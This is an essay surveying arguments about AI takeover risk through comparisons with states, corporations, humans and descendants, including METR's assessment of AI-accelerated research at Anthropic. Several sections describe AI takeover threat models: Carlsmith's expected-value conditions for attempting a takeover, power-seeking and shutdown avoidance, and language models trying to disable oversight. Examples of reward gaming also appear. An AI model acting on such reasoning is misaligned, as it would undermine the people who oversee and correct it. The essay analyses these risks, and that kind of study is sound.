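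The "proves too much" objection is harder to make with states than with corporations, because it needs a parallel conclusion that is plainly false. Most people find it absurd to say that corporations will destroy humanity, but not that states may, because nuclear war is a known way for that to happen. But states have had nuclear weapons for about eighty years without causing such a catastrophe. Their record supports the modest claim that powerful organisations with goals of their own can be very dangerous, but gives much less support to the claim that they will destroy us unless something unusual prevents it. The author who proposed the comparison thought it unclear whether, on balance, governments support the argument for AI risk or undermine it.

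An exchange in the journal *Philosophy of AI* concerns a narrower inference and whether it also applies to states. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne had argued that AI systems will have goals that conflict with human goals, because people will build AI workers to pursue long-term aims that benefit some humans over others. They took this as one reason to doubt that very powerful AI would leave humanity alone. Svarc replied in *Defending Alignment* that nation-states fit the same description. They make long-term plans, for example when they set up sovereign wealth funds or maintain armies in peacetime. They also favour their own citizens, so they can be expected to come into serious conflict with some humans.

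Svarc thinks that these facts alone give us no substantial reason to believe that very powerful states would destroy humanity. To establish that, someone would have to describe a mechanism, such as nuclear weapons together with the psychology of the people in charge of them. Svarc asks for the same kind of mechanism in the case of AI. This parallel doesn't depend on states being safe. Svarc allows that it may be reasonable to expect states to destroy humanity within a few thousand years, but objects that the conflict between their goals and ours isn't enough to show it. A pessimist about nuclear war can agree, because that pessimism is based on the weapons.

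In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues say that they are sympathetic to the general point and meant only that conflicting goals make a good outcome less likely. They add that AI might differ from states, which keep the peace partly by deterrence, since each fears the damage the others could do. Deterrence requires roughly comparable power, and humanity might have no way to deter an AI vastly more powerful than itself. They also say that their argument covers thousands of years, and that over such a period there is a serious risk that states will cause an extinction-level catastrophe.

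The point about deterrence is a good one, because states have often conquered peoples who couldn't hurt them, as Spain did in Peru. But conquerors have usually wanted subjects who could work and pay taxes, and conquered peoples have usually survived. To argue for extinction and not just conquest, defenders have to add that an AI would have no use for humans or would gain by removing them, which is the sort of mechanism Svarc requested.

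The appeal to thousands of years supports the argument less. A danger with a 1 in 2,000 chance of occurring each year has about a 63% chance of occurring at least once in 2,000 years. Over long enough periods, nearly any persistent danger becomes likely, including many that nobody would call the default outcome. We can easily accept that states are dangerous on this timescale, but that gives us little evidence about whether AI is dangerous in this century.

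Cappelen and colleagues also suggest making the argument less abstract. A state that seeks power may spare its rivals because it cares at least a little about their people, and an AI might spare humans for the same reason. Cappelen and colleagues think catastrophe would be more likely if people treated AI systems badly, by constantly destroying and replacing them, taking the products of their labour and frustrating most of their goals. Whether that happens depends on human decisions, which are not part of the general theses about goals and power.

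### Accepting the conclusion about corporations

The defenders who denied that corporations could overpower humanity still accept a version of Grace's conclusion. They think economic competition could eventually lead to very bad outcomes, because firms that sacrifice everything else for profit may drive out firms that don't, but they expect this to take much longer than the development of dangerous AI.

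*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies and states have served human interests partly because they needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and a generally cooperative public. If AI can do most of this work better and more cheaply, companies and governments will have less reason to give people what they want. Each company may replace its employees only because its competitors are doing so. People could lose most of their influence this way without any AI system deciding to seize power.

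Grace considered that corporations may be safe because they consist of people, but that could change. An official who refuses to carry out a harmful policy, or an employee who reports a crime, restrains an organisation only as long as it needs officials and employees. The good behaviour of human-staffed companies is therefore weak evidence about how companies run by AI systems would behave.

Kulveit and colleagues see a danger from corporations and states after AI has changed them, whereas Grace's parallel argument concludes that corporations as such will probably ruin the future. Their reasoning relies little on the orthogonality thesis or on a scheming machine. So if they are right, the conclusion that AI is dangerous still holds, but their reasoning adds little support for the abstract argument that Grace set out to test.

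A critic can reply that people already live among organisations that outwit them. Companies sometimes use clever marketing to sell us things that don't work, yet most of us are much better off than people were in the Stone Age, when humans were more directly in control. People worried about gradual disempowerment can answer that a trend may help people for a long time and then start to harm them. More effective marketing may have helped buyers on the whole so far, while superhuman persuasion might leave them unable to judge what they are buying. But the same technology could filter advertisements and write honest reviews. This route to disaster is plausible, though nobody has shown that it is likely.

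### Companies that improve themselves

In the fast version of the third step in Grace's case for AI risk, an AI improves its own design, the improved AI does this even better, and after several rounds it is far beyond human ability. Hanson has often objected that corporations improve themselves too. In Benkard's summary, the world already contains superhuman intelligences that optimise themselves, and they do not seem to be destroying it. A company can reorganise its research department to find better ways of organising research, but the gains usually come slowly.

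Hanson made the idea more specific in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, later published as a book. He imagined a company called UberTool that makes tools for making better tools. It keeps its best tools to itself and plans to keep improving them until it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of success.

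In *The Betterness Explosion* (2011), he imagines a parallel case. Everyone wants things to be better, but suppose progress is slow because nobody has found the grand unified theory of betterness. Someone who discovered the basics could use them to become healthier, richer, more attractive and better organised, and to improve the theory itself. After a few rounds of improvement, this person might start unbeatable businesses, win elections or build a conquering army, and could soon own or rule the world. It would therefore be very important that the first person to discover the theory was nice.

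Hanson expects readers to find this silly, because there is probably no such theory to discover. "Better" describes what we want from things, and the many things we want have little in common. He thinks the same is largely true of "intelligent". An intelligent person or company has many useful abilities, and improving them all usually means working on each separately. The exception is when an artificial restriction is removed. When a drugged person sobers up, many mental abilities improve together, but the gain can't be repeated. Hanson doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, but he wants clearer signs that a powerful general theory of intelligence exists before he takes the fear especially seriously.

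He also thinks that organisms, economies and software typically improve through many small changes rather than a few central innovations, according to notes that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, made of a 2016 conversation with him. Even so, *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him as writing that the world economy, which now doubles every fifteen years, may begin to double every few months at some point in the next few centuries. But he expects the economy to speed up as a whole, and doubts that one project would leave everybody else behind.

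Readers of the betterness post objected that Hanson had chosen an empty concept. Better tea and better cars obviously have no common mechanism, whereas planning, memory and learning might. They also pointed out that improvement doesn't require a theory. A programmer can add a component to an AI system, test whether the system does better, and keep the change if it does. Nobody can do this with a brain, and it is difficult with a company.

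The history of machine learning since 2011 partly supports these readers. Developers have made language models better at law, medicine and programming with much the same training methods, and without a grand theory of intelligence. Broad improvement is therefore easier than Hanson's parallel suggests. How fast improvement can build on itself is a separate question. Yudkowsky's paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, announced in *New report*, treats it as a question about returns on investment, namely how much additional intelligence a system can get by working on itself, and whether reinvesting the gains makes the process die out or grow explosively.

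### A measurement at Anthropic

Grace argued similarly in 2022 that technology already helps people improve technology without causing explosive progress, so a confident prediction of doom requires evidence that the feedback loop is fast. There is now some evidence of this kind. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and published the results on 5 November 2026 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

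METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate relies partly on an index that combines the results of many tests. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training isn't the reason. It attributes about 80% of the present acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), though it considers that number very uncertain.

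Anthropic now looks more like UberTool than any company that Hanson could have pointed to in 2008. Its researchers use unreleased models to help build the next ones, and this loop has roughly doubled the company's rate of progress on its main product in about a year. Corporate self-improvement is usually slow, but that doesn't mean every such loop must be.

The size of the effect depends on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. The earlier Anthropic scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than its competitors do. Infobae adds that progress may have been unusually slow in the period that METR used for comparison, which would make the recent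 rate look more impressive than it is.

Evidence from Anthropic also gives some support to Hanson's claim that one has to improve many things separately. Employees with access to the best internal model estimated that it made them about twelve times as productive. METR considers these quick polls very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster to the same degree. For example, if AI makes 55% of the work twelve times as fast and leaves the other 45% unchanged, the whole job takes 0.45 + 0.55/12 ≈ 0.50 of the original time, so it goes only about twice as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the whole job would go only about 2.2 times as fast unless the remaining 45% also sped up.

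That remainder probably includes a good deal of judgement. Success at well-specified tasks is easy to check, which also makes them easier to train on. Two weeks after the Anthropic assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's tests of publicly available models on a wider range of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the tests. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, the models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

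In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues more broadly against forecasts that rely on benchmarks. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, he argues that the research tasks AI can complete in real work are much shorter than the forecasts imply. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. He uses little data from Anthropic, so his argument doesn't contradict METR's estimate, but it does make it risky to assume that a doubled rate on an index means research in general is going twice as fast.

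The argument about an intelligence explosion depends more on how the pace of progress changes from here than on the present pace. Suppose that a certain gain used to take Anthropic a year and now takes six months. If AI continues to halve the time, the next gain will take three months and the one after that six weeks. In theory, any number of further gains would then fit into the next six months. But the speed-up might resemble the recovery of Hanson's drugged person, a single improvement that came when researchers learned to work with capable assistants. Each later gain would then take another six months, or longer if new ideas also become harder to find. Comparing one earlier rate with one later rate can't show which of these futures to expect.

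METR looked for obstacles that would slow the process down. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its finding that no significant bottleneck was evident for the next twelve months. He concludes that full recursive self-improvement (RSI) may be less than a year away. METR is more cautious. Its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it says it isn't confident in its current one.

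Outsiders can't do much to resolve this, because METR let Anthropic redact its report, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish says that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster. He also notes METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training new models on its own. People still do part of the work, so METR has measured the speed of a company that uses AI, not the speed of an AI improving itself unaided.

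METR also did not equate fast progress with danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, even though METR thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

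## Human beings: why most people do not seize power

The arguments for AI risk apply even better to people than to companies. People have goals and can plan, and almost everything they want is easier to get with more money, more influence and less interference. If agents with nearly any goal have reason to seek power, most people should be trying to get as much of it as they can. A few do, but most work for a living, buy what they need, obey most laws and have no interest in ruling anyone. Many turn down promotions because they don't want the longer hours.

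### Trade, compromise and law

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who doubts the standard arguments for AI takeover, considers the claim that if you live among powerful agents who don't fully share your values, they have a convergent reason to take over from you by force. He objects that this proves too much, because it would also apply to humans. Almost everyone on Earth has different values from Barnett, if only because they care more about their own lives and families than about his. Together they could easily overpower any one person, yet they leave most people alone. If the claim were true, history would contain far more violent takeovers than it does.

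Barnett argues that most people don't seize power because crime is rarely the best way to get what they want. People who want food or a house usually do better by trading for it than by stealing it. Barnett finds shared values a poor explanation for good behavior, since people who agreed about everything would hardly need criminal law. On this view, the law is a compromise that lets agents with conflicting aims pursue them without hurting one another. Greater intelligence needn't destroy this compromise. If genetically enhanced people gradually joined society, some would work in the legal system, which would get better at catching clever criminals.

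Neanderthals are an obvious counterexample. They presumably had chances to trade and compromise with our species, but they died out, perhaps largely because of us. Barnett accepts that such things can happen and that AI is risky. He uses the parallel with humans to challenge the stronger claim that we should expect violent takeover by default.

The law restrains people largely because anyone who breaks it faces a much stronger group that will enforce it. So Barnett's argument, like the one from deterrence between states, applies best to a world of many AI systems, none of which could defeat the rest. Even there, the systems might keep the peace among themselves without protecting humans. Human law has treated animals this way, and they cannot enforce a bargain.

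### The claim the argument needs

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) uses human restraint to show that the argument for AI risk requires a strong reading of instrumental convergence. Most people pursue some power when they apply for a job, and this is harmless. The strong reading, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue things like power so far that humanity would permanently lose control of its future if they succeeded.

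Thorstad would find more money useful and hopes to be paid every month, but would not rob a bank tomorrow even if sure of getting away with it, because Thorstad also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Very few people try to rule the world, and Thorstad doesn't think this is only because they expect to fail. Most find the prospect unappealing. An agent that values several things won't sacrifice all the others to get more of one useful thing, such as money or power.

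Defenders usually answer that AI systems will be misaligned and so will lack these scruples. Thorstad replies that whether they lack them depends on how misaligned they are. An AI that cared slightly too much about whether people drink green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. A dangerous AI would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or want something else so much that it would accept human disempowerment to get it.

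Training has produced the wrong goal in many cases. Researchers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a much worse case, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours to speed up its trials.

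Thorstad thinks that such failures are typical of simple systems with crude goals, and that language models understand what people mean. When Thorstad put Russell's scenario to GPT-4o, by then far from the best model available, it refused to infect anyone and gave sensible moral reasons. But this shows only that the model can give the right answer. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis have always allowed that a dangerous mind could answer moral questions well. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) cites several experiments in which language models behaved worse, for example by trying to disable their oversight mechanisms.

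Thorstad's stronger point is that no known failure comes close to the kind of misalignment the argument requires. To show that such errors could lead to catastrophe, defenders of the argument have to explain why the errors would become more serious as systems improve. Thorstad expects them to become rarer, as people's errors do when they gain experience.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

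Some researchers have tried to prove instrumental convergence. The best-known result is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019). The paper models an agent that moves among a finite number of states, receives a certain reward in each, and always acts to collect as much reward as possible.

A small example shows how the proof works. An agent stands at a fork. If it goes left, it shuts down forever. If it goes right, it can choose between two rooms and stay in the one it prefers. Suppose shutdown and the two rooms are worth 1, 2 and 3 to the agent, in some order. Shutdown is worth 3 in two of the six possible orders, so the agent goes left in two cases and right in four.

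The general result depends on swapping values. In any order where the agent prefers shutdown, swapping the values of shutdown and the first room makes the agent prefer the first room and go right. So every order that favours shutdown has a partner that favours staying on, and there are also orders in which the second room is best. For any starting rewards, at least as many ways of shuffling them favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one. In the theorem, "most" reward functions favour keeping options open in this sense.

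Turner and colleagues apply the result to the video game Pac-Man, keeping the maze and the ghosts but ignoring the usual score. If Pac-Man dies immediately, the game can end in only one way, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities, so for most reward functions it is best not to die immediately.

They define the power of a state as roughly how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent with only one place to go can expect a reward of 1/2. An agent that can choose the better of two places can expect 2/3, and one with 99 to choose from can expect 0.99. By this definition, a living agent nearly always has more power than one that has shut down.

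The theorem assumes that the agent can observe its whole environment and always acts optimally, which no real system does. A sequel by Turner and Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), drops both assumptions. It covers agents that choose partly at random or settle for a good enough result, as long as changing an agent's goal can redirect its behaviour. It also strengthens the original result. In a small example from the first paper, it guarantees that at least three-quarters of the shuffled reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, up from half.

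The theorem doesn't prove too much when applied to human beings. Most people avoid death, and many save money partly to keep their options open. The absurd conclusion appears only when someone goes from "most agents would stay alive" to "most agents would seize control of everyone else". Turner and colleagues don't prove that step. They conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower anyone.

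Thorstad similarly argues that the theorem doesn't show that an AI would try to disempower humanity, though it would help explain why an AI already trying to do so would resist being switched off. An agent that wants to save the whales has reason to put itself in a good position to do so, and that counts as seeking power in the theorem's sense.

Thorstad's next objection uses the theorem's own method of counting. Suppose the engineers replace shutdown with "Dreamland", a huge network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it only does harmless things, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, which seems to solve the problem of shutdown. A defender will say that no sophisticated agent would choose Dreamland just because it has more states, since the agent would regard all the sheep-counting states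 as much the same. That is a reasonable answer, but it means that the number of options matters less than how the agent values them, including the thousands of options that supposedly give it a reason to avoid shutdown.

Thorstad also asks why anyone should care about shuffled values. Suppose you can help an old lady across the road, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and you prefer these options in that order. There are 24 ways to shuffle your values, and 18 of them put a crime first. But your upbringing and nature made you far more likely to have some values than others, so the count doesn't mean that you are lucky not to be a criminal, or that you would be more likely to become one if someone thought of a fifth option.

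Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They note that some shuffles may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but they add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The theorem doesn't support that last claim, which is about what designers can achieve. Thorstad knows how human upbringing usually turns out because billions of people have been through it, but nobody has comparable experience of training superintelligent machines.

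### When nobody knows what the agent wants

Gallow asks what we could predict about a superintelligence if its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. This assumption is generous to the argument for AI risk, because developers presumably have some influence over their systems' desires. Even so, the results are surprisingly weak. In any single decision, random desires are equally likely to favour either of two given options. Three tendencies appear when there are more options or a series of decisions.

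One is a mild preference for acts with predictable results. An act that could lead to many outcomes will probably have a middling value overall, while a predictable act may be very good or very bad, so the predictable act is more often the best one available. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, the agent chooses the most predictable act 38% of the time and the least predictable 29%.

The agent also tends to preserve its desires. Suppose it can either keep them and then choose between two prizes, or change them and certainly take the first prize. If the three possible outcomes have independent random values, keeping its desires is best two times out of three, because two of the three outcomes follow from keeping them.

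For much the same reason, the agent tends to prefer choices that lead to further choices. If it can take today's prize or wait for one of four others, it will wait four times out of five. Gallow shows that this is not a preference for survival, let alone for power. Suppose the agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. With random desires, it will probably play, because playing can lead to many more choices.

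These tendencies don't make any particular act likely. Someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either. Similarly, even if a random superintelligence were somewhat more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, it might be unlikely to do either.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung set these results aside because most of them concern single decisions, whereas a dangerous AI would probably carry out a long plan. They add that what Gallow says about series of decisions doesn't contradict instrumental convergence. Another weakness is that Gallow's random desires hardly resemble goals. An agent with such desires values each complete way the world could be separately, so it might love a world with a million paperclips and hate one with a million and one. An agent that simply wants paperclips has more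 orderly desires, and factories will help it in nearly every situation. But assuming that AI systems will have such orderly goals means assuming something about what they want, which Gallow thinks the argument requires.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence but finds that we often can't use it to predict what an agent will do, because different agents want different kinds of power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. An agent can rule one out and leave the other nine equally likely, or raise the chance of one to 25% and leave the other nine at about 8% each. An agent that likes every outcome but one should rule out the bad one, which makes a good outcome certain. An agent that likes only one outcome should raise its chance to 25%, since ruling out another would raise it only to 11%. Neither option gives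 more power in a sense that would let us predict the choice of an agent whose preferences we don't know.

This difficulty disappears if one of the options is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever it wants, an agent of the kind Tarsney considers can't expect to do better than that, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most informative about agents with a good chance of gaining such power, and is little help in understanding agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't come close and trying would mean giving up a quiet private life.

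This disanalogy reply explains why the thesis fails to predict human behaviour and why it might better predict a superintelligence's. But it requires the extra premise that some AI systems will be able to take control of nearly everything. Tarsney also points out that one agent's power doesn't always reduce another's. If friends ordering a pizza are all so polite that they would accept anyone's suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. Power becomes a source of conflict when agents want different things and won't give way.

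### Whether extreme power is useful enough

Philosophers have often used convergent reasons to reach optimistic conclusions. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, cites Kant's argument that we should sometimes help people in need. On a common reading, Kant argues that people have limited strength and knowledge, so everyone will need help at some point, whatever their goals. Everyone therefore has reason to want a world in which people help one another. This explains well why human goals converge on cooperation, but it may not apply to an AI that doesn't need anybody's help.

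Sharadin's own objection is that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some alternative. Suppose someone wants a job and would certainly get it by writing to either the head of department or the dean, but would not get it by writing to the president of the college. Writing to the head promotes the goal compared with writing to the president, but not compared with writing to the dean. Similarly, an AI that wants to prove a theorem may do better by seizing every computer on Earth than by doing nothing, but it doesn't follow that seizing them is better than renting a few.

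Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that an AI would gain a great deal by disempowering humanity and, if it were sufficiently superior, would lose little by doing so. They expect developers to build systems with open-ended goals, such as maximising pleasure, because such systems would be useful. These goals have no limit in time or space, unlike the goal of having fun tonight, so an AI could achieve them better with an extreme quantity of resources than with a moderate one. An AI also doesn't have to choose between seeking power and using more direct methods. People drink water to stay alive and also look after their health in other ways, and an AI that can do many things at once might work on proving a theorem while it takes over computers.

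This is a good answer if the AI wants as much as possible of something and doesn't mind what happens to people. But Gallow objects to the assumption that a takeover would have little downside for a superintelligence. A downside is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the downsides will be small is already assuming something about the agent's desires. Great intelligence may make a takeover easy, but an AI that cares about people would still see serious downsides to it.

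Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also consider an AI that, as people often do, relies on many habits reinforced by training instead of pursuing a single consistent goal. They think such an AI would still learn to plan, because planning is so useful, and would notice the advantages of power. They grant that systems with limited goals or less consistent motives may be less drawn to extreme power. But they don't find the uncertainty reassuring, because we would have good reason to worry about superintelligent aliens on their way to Earth even if every argument about the aliens' intentions had failed.

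### When a takeover is worth attempting

Carlsmith, whose 2021 report gave one of the fullest versions of the argument for AI risk, has since set out the conditions under which an AI would rationally try to take over the world. It must be able to make plans and carry them out reliably. People often fail to do this, for example when they resolve to go to the gym and then don't go. The AI must also care about what happens in the world over a long enough period. An AI that only has to fetch coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that would take a month.

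Even an AI that meets these conditions must decide whether a takeover is worth attempting. That depends on how well it could do without one, how much more it would gain by succeeding, how likely it is to succeed, how bad failure would be and how much it objects to the methods it would have to use. In the simplest case, it should try only if

p × (value of success) + (1 − p) × (value of failure) > value of cooperating,

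where p is the chance of success. Suppose the agent values success at 1, failure at 0 and cooperation at 0.6. It should attempt a takeover only if p is above 0.6. If cooperation already gives it nearly everything it wants, say 0.99, then p must be above 0.99.

The other values also matter. If the first agent expects a terrible punishment for failure, which it values at −1, it needs a chance of success above 80%. If it expects its developers to replace it next week and values cooperation at only 0.05, a 6% chance is enough. An agent may also dislike the methods so much that it values success at only 0.5. If it values cooperation at 0.6 and failure at 0, it won't attempt a takeover even if certain to succeed.

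Carlsmith thinks that the classic arguments depend heavily on the assumption that an AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. If p is almost 1, the agent can ignore the consequences of failure, and a small gain can tempt it. If it objects to one method, such as killing people, it can look for another. With a lower p or fewer possible methods, its other motives matter much more, and developers may be able to prevent a takeover by instilling fairly crude inhibitions against lying or causing harm. Carlsmith says that discussions of AI risk, including the 2021 report, seldom examine these trade-offs in detail.

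### Three explanations of human restraint

The calculation suggests three reasons why people don't try to seize power, and each has a different implication for AI.

The simplest explanation for why most people do not seize power is that they would fail. An ordinary person's chance of taking over the world is practically zero, so almost no set of values would make it rational to try. If this explains human restraint, we can infer very little from it about an AI with a good chance of success, but we can infer something about weaker systems, which might cooperate for the same reason. Carlsmith hopes that people can use such systems to improve security and alignment research before more powerful ones arrive.

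People may also refrain from seizing power because their goals are modest. Most want a home, friends, interesting work and some respect, and a world empire would add little to these. An AI with similarly limited goals would be safer than one that wanted as much as possible of something. But modest goals give less protection against a takeover as its chance of success rises. The agent that values cooperation at 0.99 would still attempt a takeover if its chance of success were 0.999. Bostrom's paperclip-making AI has the same problem, because its goal is modest but it could use ever more resources to keep checking that the goal has been met.

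Moral motives can restrain an agent even when its attempt to seize power would be certain to succeed. If people hold back mainly because they think it wrong to rule others by force, an AI with the same conviction would be safe even if it were extremely powerful. Its safety would depend on whether training had given it that conviction and whether the conviction would persist in situations very different from training.

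The best evidence about these explanations would come from people who had a good chance of seizing power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, citing Carlsmith, find it plausible that many humans would take control of humanity if they could do so securely. If that's true, the parallel argument's conclusion is much less absurd than it looks, and defenders can accept it. Absolute rulers have rarely given up their power voluntarily, which is some evidence for this view. But such rulers tend to be unusually ambitious, so their behavior may not be a good guide to what most people would do.

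More ordinary kinds of power suggest that morality does matter. Parents have almost complete control over their small children, and nurses often look after patients who couldn't report a theft. Some abuse their position, but most don't, even when they would probably get away with it. A low chance of success doesn't easily explain this. But evolution gave people a strong attachment to their children and a concern for their reputations, and an AI would have to acquire anything similar from its training. Ruling the world is also a far greater temptation than stealing from a patient.

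### Which plan an AI would choose

Some writers argue that an AI's motives hardly matter because the danger comes from the tasks themselves. Suppose an AI were asked to do something extremely difficult, such as building a device that copies a human mind onto a computer. Most of the plans that would work might also involve gaining dangerous amounts of power, in which case any AI that succeeded would probably have followed a dangerous plan.

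Turner, who helped prove the power-seeking theorem, rejects this reasoning in a later essay. Facts about the world determine which plans would work and how much less likely the safe ones are to succeed, a difference Turner calls the alignment tax. But whether an AI accepts the lower chance of success depends on how it makes decisions, which Turner calls its psychology. A system that always picks the plan most likely to succeed won't accept it, while one that rejects every harmful plan will, and will sometimes fail at the task. Students who could improve their chances of a scholarship by sabotaging their rivals face the same kind of choice, and most of them accept the lower chance.

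Turner claims only that nobody can predict a dangerous plan without assuming something about how the AI chooses, not that advanced AI will be safe. Even to say that most successful plans are dangerous, one needs a rule for how much weight to give each plan. Counting all plans equally, or giving shorter ones more weight, amounts to a guess about which plans an AI will consider.

One critic replied that counting the possible outcomes can be informative even if how an outcome is selected matters in principle. If two containers of gas are joined by an opening, anyone who closes it will almost certainly find that neither side has more than 55% of the particles, because very few arrangements are that uneven. A device that tracked the particles and opened and shut the gap at the right moments could produce an uneven result, but people don't use one, so the count explains the result well. The critic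 wasn't sure whether AI is similar. The example is hard to apply to AI because developers do use something like this device: training is meant to make some behaviour much more likely than the rest, and the danger depends on how well it works.

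## Descendants and other people's values

Arguments for AI risk are about successors who don't exist yet, will be more capable than we are, and may want different things. Our descendants also fit this description. In an essay on the intelligence explosion, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wrote that machines would surpass humans in manufacturing, science, charisma and strategy, so humans would have nothing to offer them in trade. The machines might incidentally destroy what humans value unless someone specifically programmed them to preserve it. In a short reply, since reposted as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"*, Hanson quoted this passage with "descendants" in place of the machines and argued that the worry applied just as well to them.

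Hanson bases this on three long trends. Human power has grown, its growth has sped up in jumps such as the arrival of farming and then of industry, and values have changed faster whenever power has grown faster. If these trends continue and people live at least as long as they do now, each lifetime will contain more change. Old people will increasingly share the world with younger, more powerful people whose values they dislike. Hanson thinks it matters little whether those successors are machines or biological beings, or whether their power comes from intelligence or brute strength.

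This reply doesn't yet show that the argument proves too much, because the argument's conclusion about descendants isn't plainly false. Hanson thinks that conflict between generations is real and will get worse. His challenge is that, to be consistent, people who fear AI should either fear their descendants as much or explain the difference.

Hanson repeated the challenge after the release of ChatGPT. He expects technology and the economy to change more than fifty times faster within about a century, and culture to keep pace. Our descendants would then be "unaligned" with us even without AI, and some of us might live to meet them. He sees three main differences between this future and one in which a single AI suddenly improves itself and kills everyone. First, the AI is made of metal and mathematics, which he doubts matters. Second, it changes much faster, which he finds implausible. Third,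 a single dominant AI is less likely than a whole society to respect the property of people who have become obsolete. In a society of many improved minds, older ones might retire and live off their investments, though he admits nothing guarantees this.

### An absurd conclusion

Hanson (2025) reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, and he thinks its arguments "prove way too much". In his paraphrase, they argue that we can infer little from an AI's training about what it will want once it is powerful, and that most of the things it could want would lead it to kill us. He also paraphrases them as saying that happy minds are rare among possible minds, so the AI probably won't enjoy the future either.

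Hanson replies that natural selection and culture shape people in much the same way. He divides all future creatures into a small group, "us", and a large group, "them". By the same reasoning, we can't predict what they will want and they will be stronger, so they will kill us. It would follow that we must prevent them from ever existing, which almost nobody accepts.

A commenter on *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* answered with a comparison to engines. Most ways of putting iron together don't produce a working engine, so random changes to a car's design would ruin its engine. But engineers can change the design without ruining the engine, because they choose their changes carefully. Similarly, people who enjoy life can deliberately bring up other people who enjoy life.

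This is a good answer if people have steered changes in human values. Hanson thinks they mostly haven't, because cultures have spread by growing and being copied, not by winning arguments. If he is right, human values have survived thousands of years of changes that nobody designed. Either such changes are less destructive than defenders of the argument assume, or something about human beings limits them. A defender who chooses the second explanation has to say what that limit is and why AI systems will lack it.

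Hanson also suspects that training tells us something about what a mind will later want. Falk Lieder, commenting on a copy of Hanson's review, argues that the book's examples were predictable. Animals need to detect food and mates, and their detectors check only a few features, so we should expect new things with the same features, such as ice cream or an artificial sweetener, to set them off. Another commenter, Erich Grunewald, replies that nobody could have predicted poetry, chess or monasteries this way. He suspects we can foresee that training will misfire, but not how. That would justify concern, but it gives no reason to think that most of the surprises will be deadly.

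### How different could descendants be?

Anyone who argues that we should treat AI systems as our descendants has to show that these systems will resemble descendants in the ways that matter. The writer who reposted Hanson's 2012 reply points out that we could also describe the design of a nuclear weapon or a computer virus as our descendant, and that would be no reason to treat it like a daughter.

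Hanson tried to show this in a 2023 article in the magazine Quillette. He argued that developers are giving AI systems human tendencies, such as love, laughter and a liking for music and law, because customers want AI that fits into human life. He said those systems will help build later ones and pass the tendencies on. *Problems with Robin Hanson’s Quillette Article On AI* agrees that such systems would be our descendants and would welcome them, but objects that nobody knows how to build them. So the dispute over the word "descendant" is about what training produces, and neither side can settle that by choosing a better analogy.

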